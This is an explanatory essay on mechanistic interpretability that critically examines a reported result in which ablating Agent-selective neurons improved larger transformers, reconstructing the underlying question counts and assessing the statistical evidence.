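# When Removing Specialised Neurons Improves Larger Transformers: Redundancy, Overlap, Suppression and the Evidence for Interference

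## Neurons, selectivity and what an ablation measures

Transformers are the neural networks behind today's large language models. A transformer takes in text and predicts what comes next, using millions or billions of numerical weights that a training process adjusted until the predictions were good. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what the individual parts of such a network do. One of their standard tools is ablation, which means switching a part off, running the model again and seeing what gets worse.

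Deleting neurons that specialise in a task usually makes a model worse at that task. Griffiths and Musolesi (2026) reported an exception in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*. Deleting neurons that respond mostly to the doer of an action made their two smaller models worse at finding the doer, but made their two larger models better. Judging that result requires knowing what a neuron is, what makes it "selective", and what the sign of an ablation result means.

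### Inside a transformer

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Each layer of the model reads the vector, computes an update and adds it to the vector. After any layer, the vector is therefore the sum of the token's original vector and everything the layers have added so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. The residual stream does no processing itself, and the layers affect one another only through it.

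A layer has two parts. Its attention heads move information between tokens: a head reads from the stream at one token and writes to the stream at another, which is how a model that has reached "bit" can still make use of "the dog" a few words back. The other part, the MLP block (for multilayer perceptron, also called the feed-forward block), works on each token separately. It takes the stream vector h at that token and computes

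m = φ(W_in h + b)

and then adds W_out m to the stream. Here W_in and W_out are matrices of weights, b is a vector of offsets, and φ is a simple curve that the block applies to each number on its own. In Griffiths and Musolesi's models φ is the GELU function, which passes large positive inputs almost unchanged and turns negative ones into small negative values near zero. The vector m is typically four times as long as h. A neuron, in the definition that Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, use, is one coordinate of m.

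*Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) describes a neuron as one row of W_in, which determines which inputs activate it, and one column of W_out, which determines what it adds to the residual stream when active. The neuron's entire contribution at a token is its activation, a single number, multiplied by that column. The smallest GPT-2 model, a common test subject, has a residual stream 768 numbers wide and 3,072 neurons in each of its twelve layers, or 36,864 in all.

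After the last layer, one more matrix turns the stream into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A higher logit means a more probable next token. Because the stream is a sum, we can calculate how much each neuron adds directly to a given logit, and the amount can be negative. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2 and its column lowers the logit of "Mary" by 0.3 per unit. Its direct contribution is −0.6, so deleting the neuron would raise that logit by 0.6 if nothing else changed. Something else generally does change, because later layers take the altered stream as input. Negative contributions are common. Across eighteen models, Oskin found that the contributions against the predicted token totalled a median of seven times the net contribution in its favour. He attributes most of that total to housekeeping in the stream rather than to a rival answer.

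### Selective neurons

A neuron is selective, or specialised, when it is much more active for one category of input than for others. Griffiths and Musolesi's categories are semantic roles, the parts that phrases play in an event: the Agent does something, and other phrases give its time, its place or its manner. Their measure is a ratio:

selectivity = mean activation on the target role ÷ mean activation across all roles

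The highest value they list, 40.7 for Agent, belongs to neuron 41 in the first layer of their second-smallest model. (They chose the neurons to delete by a different statistical criterion, and give the ratio for the most selective ones.)

A ratio this large shows that the neuron distinguishes Agents from other roles, but it is a poor guide to how strongly the neuron fires. Agents make up 20.8% of the answers in the validation data. A neuron that never goes negative has the highest ratio when it fires only on Agents. Its average over all examples is then 0.208 of its average on Agents, which gives a ratio of about 4.8. Counting the eight role categories equally would raise that limit only to 8. To reach 40, the neuron must take negative values on other roles, as GELU allows, so that the positive and negative activations nearly cancel in the denominator.

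Papers also differ in what they mean by "selective". For language models, Dravid and colleagues compare a neuron's output column with the vector for each token in the vocabulary, and count the neuron as selective if it aligns strongly with only a few tokens. A neuron could be selective by one paper's definition but not by another's.

Both tests leave out what the rest of the model does with the signal. A neuron might fire at every Agent but write in a direction that later layers barely read. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, looked for neurons specific to Chinese or to English in 17 models. They ranked the neurons by an estimate of how much disturbing each one would change the model's error, then deleted the top fraction. Deleting the Chinese neurons hurt Chinese reliably more than English in all 17 models, but deleting the English neurons hurt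 English reliably more than Chinese in only five. When they repeated the test on nine of the models, ranking neurons by how strongly they fired for each language, each effect was reliable in seven. The neurons that respond most are therefore not the same set as the neurons the model depends on most.

Deleting a neuron can change a prediction even when the predicted word is not among those the neuron promotes most. Oskin describes a neuron that fires on past-tense verbs and auxiliaries such as "went" and "did" and mainly promotes word endings. In a sentence about a Brexit referendum, the model predicted "likely", which ranks below 3,000th among the words this neuron promotes, yet deleting the neuron changed the prediction.

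Doubts about whether selective neurons matter predate large language models. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) reviews earlier ablation work in which highly selective units mattered no more than units with no clear preference, alongside a 2019 result in which units selective for linguistic features did matter more. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) describes a way around this dispute, which is to add a term to the training objective that rewards or penalises selectivity and measure how the whole network performs. The networks needed little selectivity, and some performed better with less. Selectivity is therefore a correlation, and an intervention is needed to find out whether a selective neuron contributes to the task.

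### The ablation effect and its sign

The ablation effect is a subtraction:

Δ = score after removal − score before removal

If a model scores 40 with a set of neurons and 37 without them, Δ is −3 points, meaning removal hurt performance. A positive Δ means removal helped. Papers differ in the order of subtraction. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) takes the score before removal minus the score after, and *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) reports an "output harm" that is positive when the model gets worse. Such figures need their signs flipped before they can be compared with Δ.

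"Removal" can also refer to different operations, because the next step of the computation requires a value in place of the neuron's activation. Zero ablation replaces the activation with 0, mean ablation with the neuron's average activation over a reference set of inputs, and resample ablation with the neuron's activation on some other input.

If a neuron's activation averages about 2 and rises to 5 on Agents, mean ablation removes the rise. Zero ablation also removes the steady 2, which was present throughout training and which later layers may have come to depend on. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that zero is an arbitrary value for the model, with no reason to be neutral. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) expect any ablation to damage the model both by removing the information the neuron carried and by producing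 internal values unlike the usual ones. When they replaced a random half of the attention activations in Mistral 7B, next-token accuracy fell from 60% to about 50% with means and 48% with zeros, and to between 18% and 27% with resampled values.

How much zero and mean ablation differ depends on the model. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) finds that the accuracy losses from the two methods correlate at 0.988 or more in most of the models tested, where average activations are very close to zero. In GPT-2, where average activations are often further from zero, the correlation is only 0.541. This matters here because GPT-2 is one of the model families in which Griffiths and Musolesi repeated their test.

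Zeroing can also create an apparent improvement that is an artefact of the method. Oskin kept only the small set of components that his method credits with a prediction and replaced everything else. The prediction survived in 33% of cases when the replacement was zero, 5% with means and 3% with resampled values. His explanation is that zeroing deletes the large mass of contributions that push against the predicted token, so its logit can end up higher than in the intact model.

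Any ablation also needs a comparison with random neurons, because removing enough neurons of any kind does some harm. In *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025), disabling 1.1% of a model's neurons, chosen for their link to grammatical categories, changed the category of the next predicted word 41.2% of the time, against 3.6% for an equal number of random neurons. The difference was much smaller in the syntactic-agreement study, where mean ablation lowered accuracy on average by 7.88% for the selected units and 5.82% for random units. Without the random comparison, the 7.88% drop would look like strong evidence of specialisation.

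### Two scores

A Δ also depends on the score it subtracts. Griffiths and Musolesi use F1 on answer spans. The model reads a question and a sentence, and must mark where in the sentence the answer starts and ends. For "The dog took a long walk in the park" and the question of what someone took, the correct span is "a long walk". Suppose the model marks "a long walk in the park". Three of its six words are right, so its precision is 1/2; it has found all three of the correct words, so its recall is 1. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two,

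F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

which here is 0.67. To see the effect on Agents alone, they average F1 over just those questions whose answer is an Agent.

F1 is easy to interpret but coarse, because it depends only on the span the model finally picks. Deleting neurons can substantially weaken the model's preference for the right span without changing F1, while a small change in preference can move F1 on a question from 0 to 1 if two spans are nearly tied.

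Much of the other work on ablation uses the logit difference, which measures the preference itself:

logit difference = logit of the right answer − logit of a named wrong answer

Gupta and colleagues give the example "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary" and the plausible wrong one is "John". A logit difference of 2 means the model gives "Mary" about 7.4 (e²) times the probability of "John". Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, recommend this score partly because it can detect components that hurt performance, which measuring probability alone can miss. This might be because a model that already gives the right answer a probability of 0.98 has almost no room to increase it, whereas the logit difference can keep rising.

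Measuring an ablation by a logit difference rather than a single logit also matters, because the difference cancels any shift the logits share. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026) reports that removing nine attention heads from Pythia 1B, an open model with a billion parameters, lowered the average logit of the correct next token from 12.19 to 9.19 but raised the loss, the usual measure of prediction error, by only 0.05. The paper treats the fall in the logit as the truer sign of damage and attributes the small change in loss to redundant pathways elsewhere in the model. A simpler reading is that the logits mostly fell together. Probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so if the loss hardly moved, the competing logits must together have fallen by nearly three as well.

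### When removal helps

Researchers usually infer that a neuron mattered if removing it hurts performance. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) provides a particularly persuasive example. Deleting neurons selective for one language task cut performance on other language tasks by 20.4%, and on tasks in other domains by less than 0.5%. The damaged models made errors of syntax and word form but could still largely reason. This pattern is strong evidence that the neurons contributed to the models' language abilities.

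A neuron can carry useful information even if ablating it gives a Δ of zero. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that when either of two components is enough to produce an answer, disabling one of them changes nothing.

A positive Δ is harder to interpret than a negative one. Griffiths and Musolesi take a negative effect as confirmation that the neurons are causally important and a positive one as a sign of interference, but the first reading has more support. Many contributions push against any given prediction, so we should expect some deletions to raise a score. Griffiths and Musolesi's result is unexpected because the neurons respond to Agents and the score measures how well the model finds Agents, yet removing the neurons lowers the score in the smaller models and raises it in the larger ones.

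## The semantic-role experiment and its reversal of sign

Griffiths and Musolesi mainly wanted to know whether a language model learns "who did what to whom" simply by learning to predict text, or whether it needs further training on that task. They froze models that had finished their general training (pre-training), trained a small classifier called a probe to identify roles from the frozen activations, and did the same with untrained models of identical design. The pre-trained models scored 12 to 19 F1 points higher, so pre-training supplies a good part of the role information. The neuron deletions were a follow-up to check whether particular neurons are necessary for learning the roles.

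### Semantic roles as questions and answers

A phrase's semantic role can differ from its grammatical position. Ana is the Agent in both "Ana broke the window" and "The window was broken by Ana", although she is the subject only in the first.

Labelling roles by hand is slow work for experts. The annotation guide for PropBank, a standard collection of sentences with role labels, is 89 pages long. *Question-Answer Driven Semantic Role Labeling* (He, Lewis and Zettlemoyer, 2015) proposed a simpler method, QA-SRL, that needs no linguistic training. Given a verb in a sentence, an annotator writes questions containing it and marks the phrase that answers each one.

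*Large-Scale QA-SRL Parsing* (FitzGerald, Michael and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the method with a sentence that begins "In 1950 Alan M. Turing published 'Computing machinery and intelligence' in Mind". The questions for "published" are below, with the matching roles added.

| Question | Answer | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Who published something? | Alan M. Turing | Agent |
| What was published? | "Computing machinery and intelligence" | Theme (the thing acted on) |
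| When was something published? | In 1950 | Time |

The questions and answer spans in Griffiths and Musolesi's test are pairs of this kind.

QA-SRL annotators do not name the roles, so Griffiths and Musolesi ran an automatic role labeller on every sentence and gave each answer the label of a phrase that overlapped at least half of it. The labeller makes some errors, with an F1 of 86.5 on a standard benchmark. By these labels, 55.8% of the validation answers are Themes, 20.8% are Agents, 8.2% are Times and 5.6% are Locations. Manner falls within the remaining 9.6%.

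The wording of a question often reveals the semantic role it asks about. When He and colleagues compared their questions with PropBank's labels, about 80% of the "who" questions that matched a label asked about the Agent, and about 89% of the "when" questions asked about the time. Because the question is part of the input, a neuron that responds only to the word "who" would look selective for Agents in this data, even if it carried no information about who did what in the sentence.

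### Choosing and removing the neurons

For the main experiment, Griffiths and Musolesi trained four transformers from scratch on WikiText-103, a dataset that *Pointer Sentinel Mixture Models* (2016) introduced. It contains about 103 million tokens from Wikipedia articles that editors had rated "Good" or "Featured". The models have two, four, six and eight layers and 0.4, 3.2, 18.9 and 56.7 million parameters respectively, excluding the embedding table, which turns tokens into vectors.

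They chose the neurons separately in each layer, starting with principal component analysis (PCA). PCA takes the activations of all the layer's neurons on all the validation examples and looks for weighted combinations of neurons that vary a lot from one example to the next. Each combination is a component, and an example's score on it is

s = v₁(a₁ − ā₁) + v₂(a₂ − ā₂) + …

where aᵢ is the activation of neuron i on that example, āᵢ is its average over all examples, and the weight vᵢ is the neuron's loading. A large loading, positive or negative, means that the neuron contributes strongly to the component.

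PCA does not use the role labels, so the next step was to check which components had anything to do with roles. Griffiths and Musolesi used analysis of variance (ANOVA), which compares the differences between the roles' average scores with the spread of scores within each role:

F = [Σ nᵣ(s̄ᵣ − s̄)² ÷ (R − 1)] ÷ [Σ Σ (s − s̄ᵣ)² ÷ (N − R)]

Here R is the number of roles, N the number of examples, nᵣ the number of examples with role r, s̄ᵣ their average score and s̄ the average score over all examples. This F is unrelated to F1. They kept a component only if p was below 0.0001, meaning that an F at least this large would occur less than once in 10,000 tries if roles made no difference to the scores.

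From each surviving component they took the five neurons with the largest loadings, ignoring sign, up to a limit of 20 neurons per layer.

A significant F shows that at least some roles differ on a component, but not which ones. Because the method ignores the sign of the loadings, a neuron that is less active on Agents can qualify as easily as one that is more active on them. To connect neurons with particular roles, Griffiths and Musolesi also list the neurons whose selectivity ratio for one role is above 10.

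The limit of 20 covers all roles together, so there are few Agent neurons. In the 3.2-million-parameter model, neurons selective for quantities filled most of the places in every layer. The Agent, Location and Manner neurons were concentrated in the first two layers, while Time neurons appeared in all four.

Griffiths and Musolesi removed a role's neurons by setting their weights to zero in the pre-trained model. They then fine-tuned the model (trained all of it further) on QA-SRL questions and measured F1 on the questions whose answer had that role. The "before removal" score comes from the same pre-trained model fine-tuned with nothing removed. Each Δ is therefore the difference in F1 between two fine-tuned models, and includes the effect of whatever the rest of the network learned to do in the neurons' absence.

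### Results on the matching role

Griffiths and Musolesi's table has an F1 column and a Δ column for each model. The F1 column must show the score after ablation, because F1 for Agents in the smallest model is 0.0% and Δ is −2.9, and a score cannot fall from zero. The table below gives the scores before ablation, calculated by subtracting Δ from F1.

| Neurons removed and role tested | 0.4M | 3.2M | 18.9M | 56.7M |
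|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 2.9 → 0.0 (−2.9) | 13.4 → 11.5 (−1.9) | 12.5 → 14.4 (+1.9) | 9.6 → 24.0 (+14.4) |
| Time | 4.8 → 2.4 (−2.4) | 14.7 → 9.8 (−4.9) | 24.4 → 22.0 (−2.4) | 12.2 → 7.3 (−4.9) |
| Location | 0.0 → 0.0 (0.0) | 0.0 → 0.0 (0.0) | 3.6 → 3.6 (0.0) | 3.6 → 3.6 (0.0) |
| Manner | 0.0 → 3.8 (+3.8) | 0.0 → 0.0 (0.0) | 3.8 → 3.8 (0.0) | 0.0 → 3.8 (+3.8) |

The sign reverses in the Agent row. Removing the Agent neurons lowers the scores of the two smaller models by 2.9 and 1.9 points but raises those of the two larger models by 1.9 and 14.4. The last figure is by far the largest in the table. Without its Agent neurons, the 56.7-million-parameter model scores two and a half times as high on Agents as it does intact.

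That gain is so large partly because the starting point is low. The intact model with 56.7 million parameters scores 9.6% on Agents, lower than the models with 3.2 and 18.9 million. It also scores half as high on Time as the 18.9-million model. Yet it is the best of the four on the full validation set, where its F1 after fine-tuning is 65.8%. Griffiths and Musolesi explain that the ablation scores come from a different, smaller subset of questions, but a smaller subset does not by itself lower an average.

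Time shows no reversal. Removing the Time neurons lowers Time F1 by 2.4 to 4.9 points in every model, as one would expect if those neurons help the model identify Time roles. Any explanation of the Agent reversal based only on model size would also need to account for its absence in Time.

The Location and Manner rows are much less informative. The two smaller models score zero on Location when intact, so their scores could not fall to reveal any dependence on Location neurons. The Manner score rises by 3.8 points in both the smallest and the largest model and does not change in the two between, so there is no trend with size.

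### Effects on the other roles

Griffiths and Musolesi also measured what each removal did to F1 over all roles together.

| Neurons removed | 0.4M (intact: 2.2) | 3.2M (intact: 6.2) | 18.9M (intact: 7.6) | 56.7M (intact: 5.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | −1.0 | −1.2 | −0.2 | +5.8 |
| Time | −1.0 | −0.2 | −0.2 | +1.0 |
| Location | 0.0 | −1.2 | +0.4 | +1.2 |
| Manner | +0.2 | −0.4 | +1.2 | +4.6 |

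Griffiths and Musolesi identify two patterns in the largest model and call both interference. One is that removing the Time neurons lowers Time F1 by 4.9 points but raises overall F1 by 1.0. Time questions are only 8.2% of the data, so the drop on them lowers the overall score by about 0.4 points, and the other questions must have gained about 1.5 points on average to produce the net rise. In Griffiths and Musolesi's account, the Time neurons help with Time and suppress more frequent roles.

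Removing the Agent neurons involves no such trade-off. It raises Agent F1 by 14.4 points and overall F1 by 5.8. Agents are 20.8% of the data, so their gain accounts for about 3.0 of the 5.8 points. The remaining 2.8 or so imply an average gain of about 3.5 points on questions about other roles. Griffiths and Musolesi conclude that these neurons have become "net interfering even for their own role".

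They write that both patterns are absent in small models. That is true for the Agent and Time neurons, but the smallest model shows a faint version of the second pattern with a different role. Removing its Manner neurons raises Manner F1 by 3.8 points and overall F1 by 0.2. The 18.9-million-parameter model also doesn't fit neatly with the larger models, since removing its Agent neurons slightly raises Agent F1 and slightly lowers overall F1.

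In the largest model, removing the neurons selective for any of the four roles raises overall F1. Removing the Manner neurons raises it by 4.6 points, almost as much as removing the Agent neurons. Manner questions make up less than a tenth of the data, so improvement on them can explain at most 0.4 of those points. All four groups of neurons may interfere with the task. But all four results are measured against a single intact run, and if that run scored unusually low, every removal would look beneficial. A comparison with random neurons would help, but the tables for these models do not include one.

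### GPT-2 and Pythia

Griffiths and Musolesi repeated the test on two families of models that other organisations had trained on far more text, and this time they included random neurons. The first family is OpenAI's GPT-2, in the versions with 124 and 355 million parameters. The second is Pythia, which Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (*Pythia*, 2023) released for research on how models change with training and size. All the Pythia models were trained on the same text, about 300 billion tokens, in the same order.

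Griffiths and Musolesi froze the model, trained only a small question-answering part on top of it, then zeroed the neurons and tested again with no further training. They describe the original procedure, which fine-tuned the whole model after removing neurons, as testing whether neurons are needed to learn a role, and this one as testing whether they are needed to use role information already in the model. They made the change partly because fine-tuning these larger models again for each ablation would have taken vastly more computing time. They ran each test with five random seeds, and the figures after ± are standard deviations over those seeds.

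| Model | Neurons removed | Δ on that role | Δ for random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 124M | Agent | −9.4 ± 2.1 | +0.1 ± 0.8 |
| GPT-2 355M | Agent | −0.8 ± 0.7 | 0.0 ± 0.5 |
| Pythia 70M | Agent | −8.3 ± 1.3 | −0.4 ± 0.8 |
| Pythia 160M | Agent | −1.5 ± 1.1 | +0.2 ± 0.5 |
| Pythia 410M | Agent | +0.5 ± 1.5 | +0.1 ± 0.6 |
| GPT-2 124M | Time | −0.5 ± 0.7 | 0.0 ± 0.5 |
| GPT-2 355M | Time | −3.9 ± 1.6 | +0.4 ± 0.6 |
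| Pythia 410M | Time | −1.2 ± 0.9 | +0.2 ± 0.3 |

Removing random neurons has almost no effect in any of the models, so the losses of 9.4 and 8.3 points in the smallest GPT-2 and Pythia models are specific to the Agent neurons. These losses are better evidence that such neurons matter than any result from the four custom models.

In both families, the loss from removing the Agent neurons shrinks as the models grow, but neither family has a model in which removing them clearly helps. GPT-2's effect is still slightly negative at 355 million parameters, and the +0.5 in Pythia 410M is a third of its standard deviation. Griffiths and Musolesi call the pattern "sign attenuation" in some places and a "sign reversal" in others, and attenuation is the better term for these two families.

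The Time neurons behave less consistently in GPT-2 than in the custom models. Removing them has almost no effect on the smaller GPT-2 but lowers the larger one's performance by 3.9 points. The larger GPT-2 therefore depends less on its Agent neurons and more on its Time neurons than the smaller one does, which a general decline in the importance of specialised neurons would not produce.

The sizes in the names "70M" and "124M" include embeddings, but the figures for the custom models do not, so comparing the families by size requires some care. Biderman and colleagues list Pythia 70M as having six layers and 18.9 million parameters without embeddings, which makes it the same size as the second-largest custom model. When the Agent neurons are removed, Pythia 70M loses 8.3 points and that custom model gains 1.9. The largest custom model gains 14.4 points, although its size falls between those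 of Pythia 70M and Pythia 160M (85 million parameters without embeddings), which both lose points.

So parameter count alone cannot determine the sign. The custom and Pythia models also differ in their training text and in the ablation procedure, and the experiment does not separate the effects of these two differences.

### Griffiths and Musolesi's interpretation

They propose that models reorganise as they grow. In the smaller models, Agent neurons help find Agents. They suggest that larger models "develop redundant or interfering representations", which they also call "miscoordinated", and that removing the neurons removes the interference. These terms describe different situations. Redundancy alone would leave the score almost unchanged, as happened in GPT-2 355M. A gain of 14.4 points needs a further explanation, such as neurons that push the rest of the model towards wrong answers.

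For Location and Manner, they propose that the roles either have no specialised neurons or are spread over many neurons. Scores so close to zero are weak evidence for this. In *Emergence and Localisation of Semantic Role Circuits in LLMs*, Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2025) found that a compact set of 20 attention heads and MLP blocks carried about 90% of the measured influence for Location in Pythia 1B. An MLP block contains thousands of neurons, so both findings could be true.

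Griffiths and Musolesi also conclude that a mechanism found in a small model may not do the same job in a larger one. Aljaafari and colleagues provide some independent support for this. They compared the 30 most important components for each role in Pythia models with 14 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. Depending on the pair of models, the shared components made up 24% to 42% of all those on either list, and the overlap in the connections between components was only 11% to 17%. However, agent was not among the eight roles they studied, and their results concern which components matter rather than whether a component has started to harm performance.

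The most important of the limitations Griffiths and Musolesi acknowledge is that every ablation result for the custom models comes from a single fine-tuning run. They respond that the qualitative pattern holds over five seeds in GPT-2 and Pythia. However, that pattern is the decline in the Agent effect, and the large positive result still rests on one run.

Another worry is the amount of training text. WikiText-103 provides about 1.8 tokens per parameter for the largest custom model, while a common rule of thumb is about 20. The model was still improving at its last checkpoint, after 131 passes through the text (by the paper's measure of a pass). Griffiths and Musolesi point out that GPT-2 had about 80 times as many tokens per parameter, and say that the reversal replicates in fully trained models. The replications don't seem to resolve this worry, because the only clear gain appears in the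 model with the least text for its size.

They also mention gaps in the QA-SRL annotations, and say that the original 2015 dataset contains about 72.4% of the answers that experts would include. But FitzGerald and colleagues measured 72.4% for their own 2018 dataset and 86.6% for the original, on a sample of 100 verbs. This error hardly affects the reversal, because a question that annotators never wrote is missing from the test both before and after the neurons are removed.

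Finally, all of these models are far smaller than today's leading systems. The largest in the study is Pythia 410M, so "larger" in Griffiths and Musolesi's results means tens or hundreds of millions of parameters.

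## How strongly the numbers support a reversal

The ablation tables for the four custom models give percentages without counts, but the percentages are enough to tell whether the gain of 14.4 points was measured on thousands of questions or a handful.

### Recovering the counts

If a test has N questions and each answer scores 0 or 1, the average must be a whole number divided by N. A test of 50 questions can produce a score of 4% or 6%, but not 5%. Griffiths and Musolesi list 20 overall scores for the custom models, four for the intact models and four for each of the four removals. All 20 end in an even digit (2.2%, 6.2%, 7.6%, 5.4% and so on), so they are multiples of 0.2%, or one question in 500. The five role shares are also multiples of 0.2%. Out of 500, they convert to 279 Themes, 104 Agents, 41 Times, 28 Locations and 48 others, which add up to exactly 500.

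The figure of 500 is a fairly safe inference. A test of 1,000 questions would also fit, but only if all 25 counts happened to be even. The paper also uses 500 validation examples in a separate analysis of how activations change during fine-tuning.

The scores for single roles provide a further check. Agent scores should be multiples of 1/104, Time scores of 1/41 and Location scores of 1/28, and they all are. The Agent effects come in three sizes, 1.9% (2/104), 2.9% (3/104) and 14.4% (15/104). For Time, the sizes are 2.4% (1/41) and 4.9% (2/41), and for Location, 3.6% (1/28). The Manner scores of 3.8% match one question in 26. The table below gives the reconstructed number of right answers before and after removal.

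| Neurons removed and role tested | Questions | 0.4M | 3.2M | 18.9M | 56.7M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 104 | 3 → 0 (−3) | 14 → 12 (−2) | 13 → 15 (+2) | 10 → 25 (+15) |
| Time | 41 | 2 → 1 (−1) | 6 → 4 (−2) | 10 → 9 (−1) | 5 → 3 (−2) |
| Location | 28 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Manner | 26 | 0 → 1 (+1) | 0 → 0 | 1 → 1 | 0 → 1 (+1) |

The whole numbers also suggest that these scores count exactly correct answers and are not F1 in the usual sense. F1 gives partial credit for a partly correct span, so the totals would almost never be whole numbers.

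Most of the effects are tiny when counted in questions. Griffiths and Musolesi place the change of sign between the models with 3.2 and 18.9 million parameters, where the Agent effect goes from two questions lost to two gained, out of 104. They describe the Time effect as consistent across sizes, but it is only one or two questions out of 41. It is a loss in all four models, which would happen one time in 16 if gains and losses were equally likely.

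### Testing the gain of 15 questions

Only one Agent effect is large enough to be worth testing. The standard test for a difference between two proportions divides the difference by the amount that chance would typically produce:

z = (p₂ − p₁) ÷ √[2p(1 − p) ÷ n]

Here n is 104, p₁ is 10/104 = 0.096, p₂ is 25/104 = 0.240, and p is the pooled proportion, 35/208 = 0.168. The square root is 0.052, so z = 0.144 ÷ 0.052 ≈ 2.8. If removal made no difference, a gap at least this large in either direction would appear about five times in 1,000 (p-value ≈ 0.005).

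But the table contains 16 comparisons, and the largest of 16 differences will often look impressive by chance. The simplest correction, Bonferroni, multiplies the p-value by the number of comparisons. That gives 0.09, which is above the conventional threshold of 0.05. Bonferroni is strict, though, and correcting for only the four Agent comparisons would give 0.02.

The formula for z also relies on a normal approximation, which can be poor for small tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated small language-model evaluations and found that error bars based on this approximation are too narrow. With 100 questions, 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. Fisher's exact test avoids the approximation but tends to be too cautious. It gives p ≈ 0.009 for this result alone and 0.14 after correcting for 16 comparisons. Bowyer and colleagues recommend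 a Bayesian method that starts by treating every accuracy as equally likely. Here it gives a 95% probability that the true gain is between about 4 and 24 points.

All of these calculations treat the two models as if they had answered different questions, but both presumably answered the same 104. If so, the strength of the evidence depends on how many individual answers changed. If removal turned 15 wrong answers right and no right answers wrong, the p-value is 0.00006. If it turned 25 wrong answers right and all ten right answers wrong, the p-value is 0.017. The published totals are compatible with both cases. QA-SRL also includes several questions about the same sentence, so these 104 questions probably provide less information than 104 independent ones would.

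None of the other three Agent effects is statistically distinguishable from zero. A fall from three right answers to none has a p-value of 0.25. A net change of two questions has a p-value of at least 0.5, which is the value if no other answers changed. The custom models alone therefore show one sizeable gain and three changes too small for their direction to be reliable. Showing a reversal also requires a reliable loss in the smaller models, and the evidence for that comes from GPT-2 and Pythia.

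### Variation between training runs

The tests above estimate how much the result might change with a different set of questions, but not how much it might change if Griffiths and Musolesi repeated the fine-tuning, which they did only once for each condition. Even two runs with nothing removed would differ somewhat, because fine-tuning involves random choices such as the order of the examples.

The size of this variation depends heavily on the task. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) fine-tuned models on standard language tests with five random seeds. The standard deviation of accuracy was about four points on some tests and less than half a point on others. An occasional run can also score well below the rest. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), three runs of a 35-billion-parameter model differed only in their seed. Two scored about 76 and the third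 68.7. The paper estimates that detecting an effect of 6.3 points would take about 11 runs per condition.

The 14.4-point gain would be unremarkable if single runs had a standard deviation of at least 5.2 points, which is only slightly more than the variation on the less stable tests. If single runs have a standard deviation of σ, the difference between two of them has a standard deviation of σ√2 and stays within 2.77σ about 95% of the time. Setting 2.77σ equal to 14.4 gives σ = 5.2.

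Griffiths and Musolesi's main results suggest that their fine-tuning is much more stable than this. Over five runs, the intact 56.7-million-parameter model averaged 65.8% on the full validation set, with a standard deviation of 0.7 points. This is a good argument against a chance result if the ablation test is similarly stable. It may not be, because the same intact model scores only 5.4% on that test.

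### One baseline for four removals

For each model size, Griffiths and Musolesi compare all four removals with the same intact run. The reconstructed number of correct answers across all 500 questions shows why this matters.

| Model tested | 0.4M | 3.2M | 18.9M | 56.7M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 11 | 31 | 38 | 27 |
| Agent neurons removed | 6 | 25 | 37 | 56 |
| Time neurons removed | 6 | 30 | 37 | 32 |
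| Location neurons removed | 11 | 25 | 40 | 33 |
| Manner neurons removed | 12 | 29 | 44 | 50 |

The intact run is the best of the five at 3.2 million parameters, so every removal appears to hurt. It is the worst of the five at 56.7 million, so every removal appears to help. This looks like interference emerging with size, but it could also be chance, if the intact run happened to do unusually well at the smaller size and unusually badly at the larger one.

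This problem also arises in medical trials that compare several treatments with a single placebo group. *Pearls and perils of an implantable defibrillator trial using a common control* explains that random variation in the shared group affects every comparison at once. When all the groups are the same size, any two comparisons have a correlation of 0.5. Suppose that removing neurons from the custom models has no effect and the five runs differ only by chance. The intact run will then come last one time in five, making all four comparisons positive. If the comparisons were independent, this would happen only one time in 16. The four gains in the largest model are therefore much weaker evidence than four independent gains would be.

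This baseline is also suspect because the intact largest model gets fewer questions right than the next smaller one. It scores 5.4% here but 65.8% on the full validation set, and the choice of questions cannot explain that gap, since chance would move an average over 500 random questions by only about two points. Stricter scoring could explain part of the gap. To explain all of it, the model would need an average F1 of 65.8% with only 5.4% of its spans exactly right, so its other answers would have to be about two-thirds correct on average.

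Another table in the paper is hard to reconcile with these baselines. It lists the layer whose ablation most affects each role, and for the smallest model it shows losses of 17 points on Location and 18 on Manner. But in the main ablation table, the same model scores zero on both roles when intact, so its scores could not fall. The two tables must use different baselines or scoring methods.

One poor baseline run would produce gains from all four removals, but it doesn't explain their sizes very well. Removing the Time or Location neurons brings the largest model to 32 or 33 right answers, close to the intact model's 27, while removing the Agent or Manner neurons brings it to 56 or 50. If the baseline were the only unusual run, the four ablated runs should be close together. On Agents alone, the ablated model's 25 right answers are well above 14, the best intact score at any size. If the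 intact model had matched the next smaller model's 13, the gain would still be 12 questions (z ≈ 2.2). An explanation by chance therefore requires at least one unusually good run as well as a poor baseline. With one run per condition, we can't rule out either that or a real effect of the Agent and Manner neurons.

Even if the gain is real, it may have little to do with Agents. About half of the overall improvement comes from other roles, and removing the Manner neurons helps almost as much. Removing the Manner neurons could also raise Agent scores, but the tables don't report them. If those scores rose by a similar amount, selectivity for Agents would play no special part in the result.

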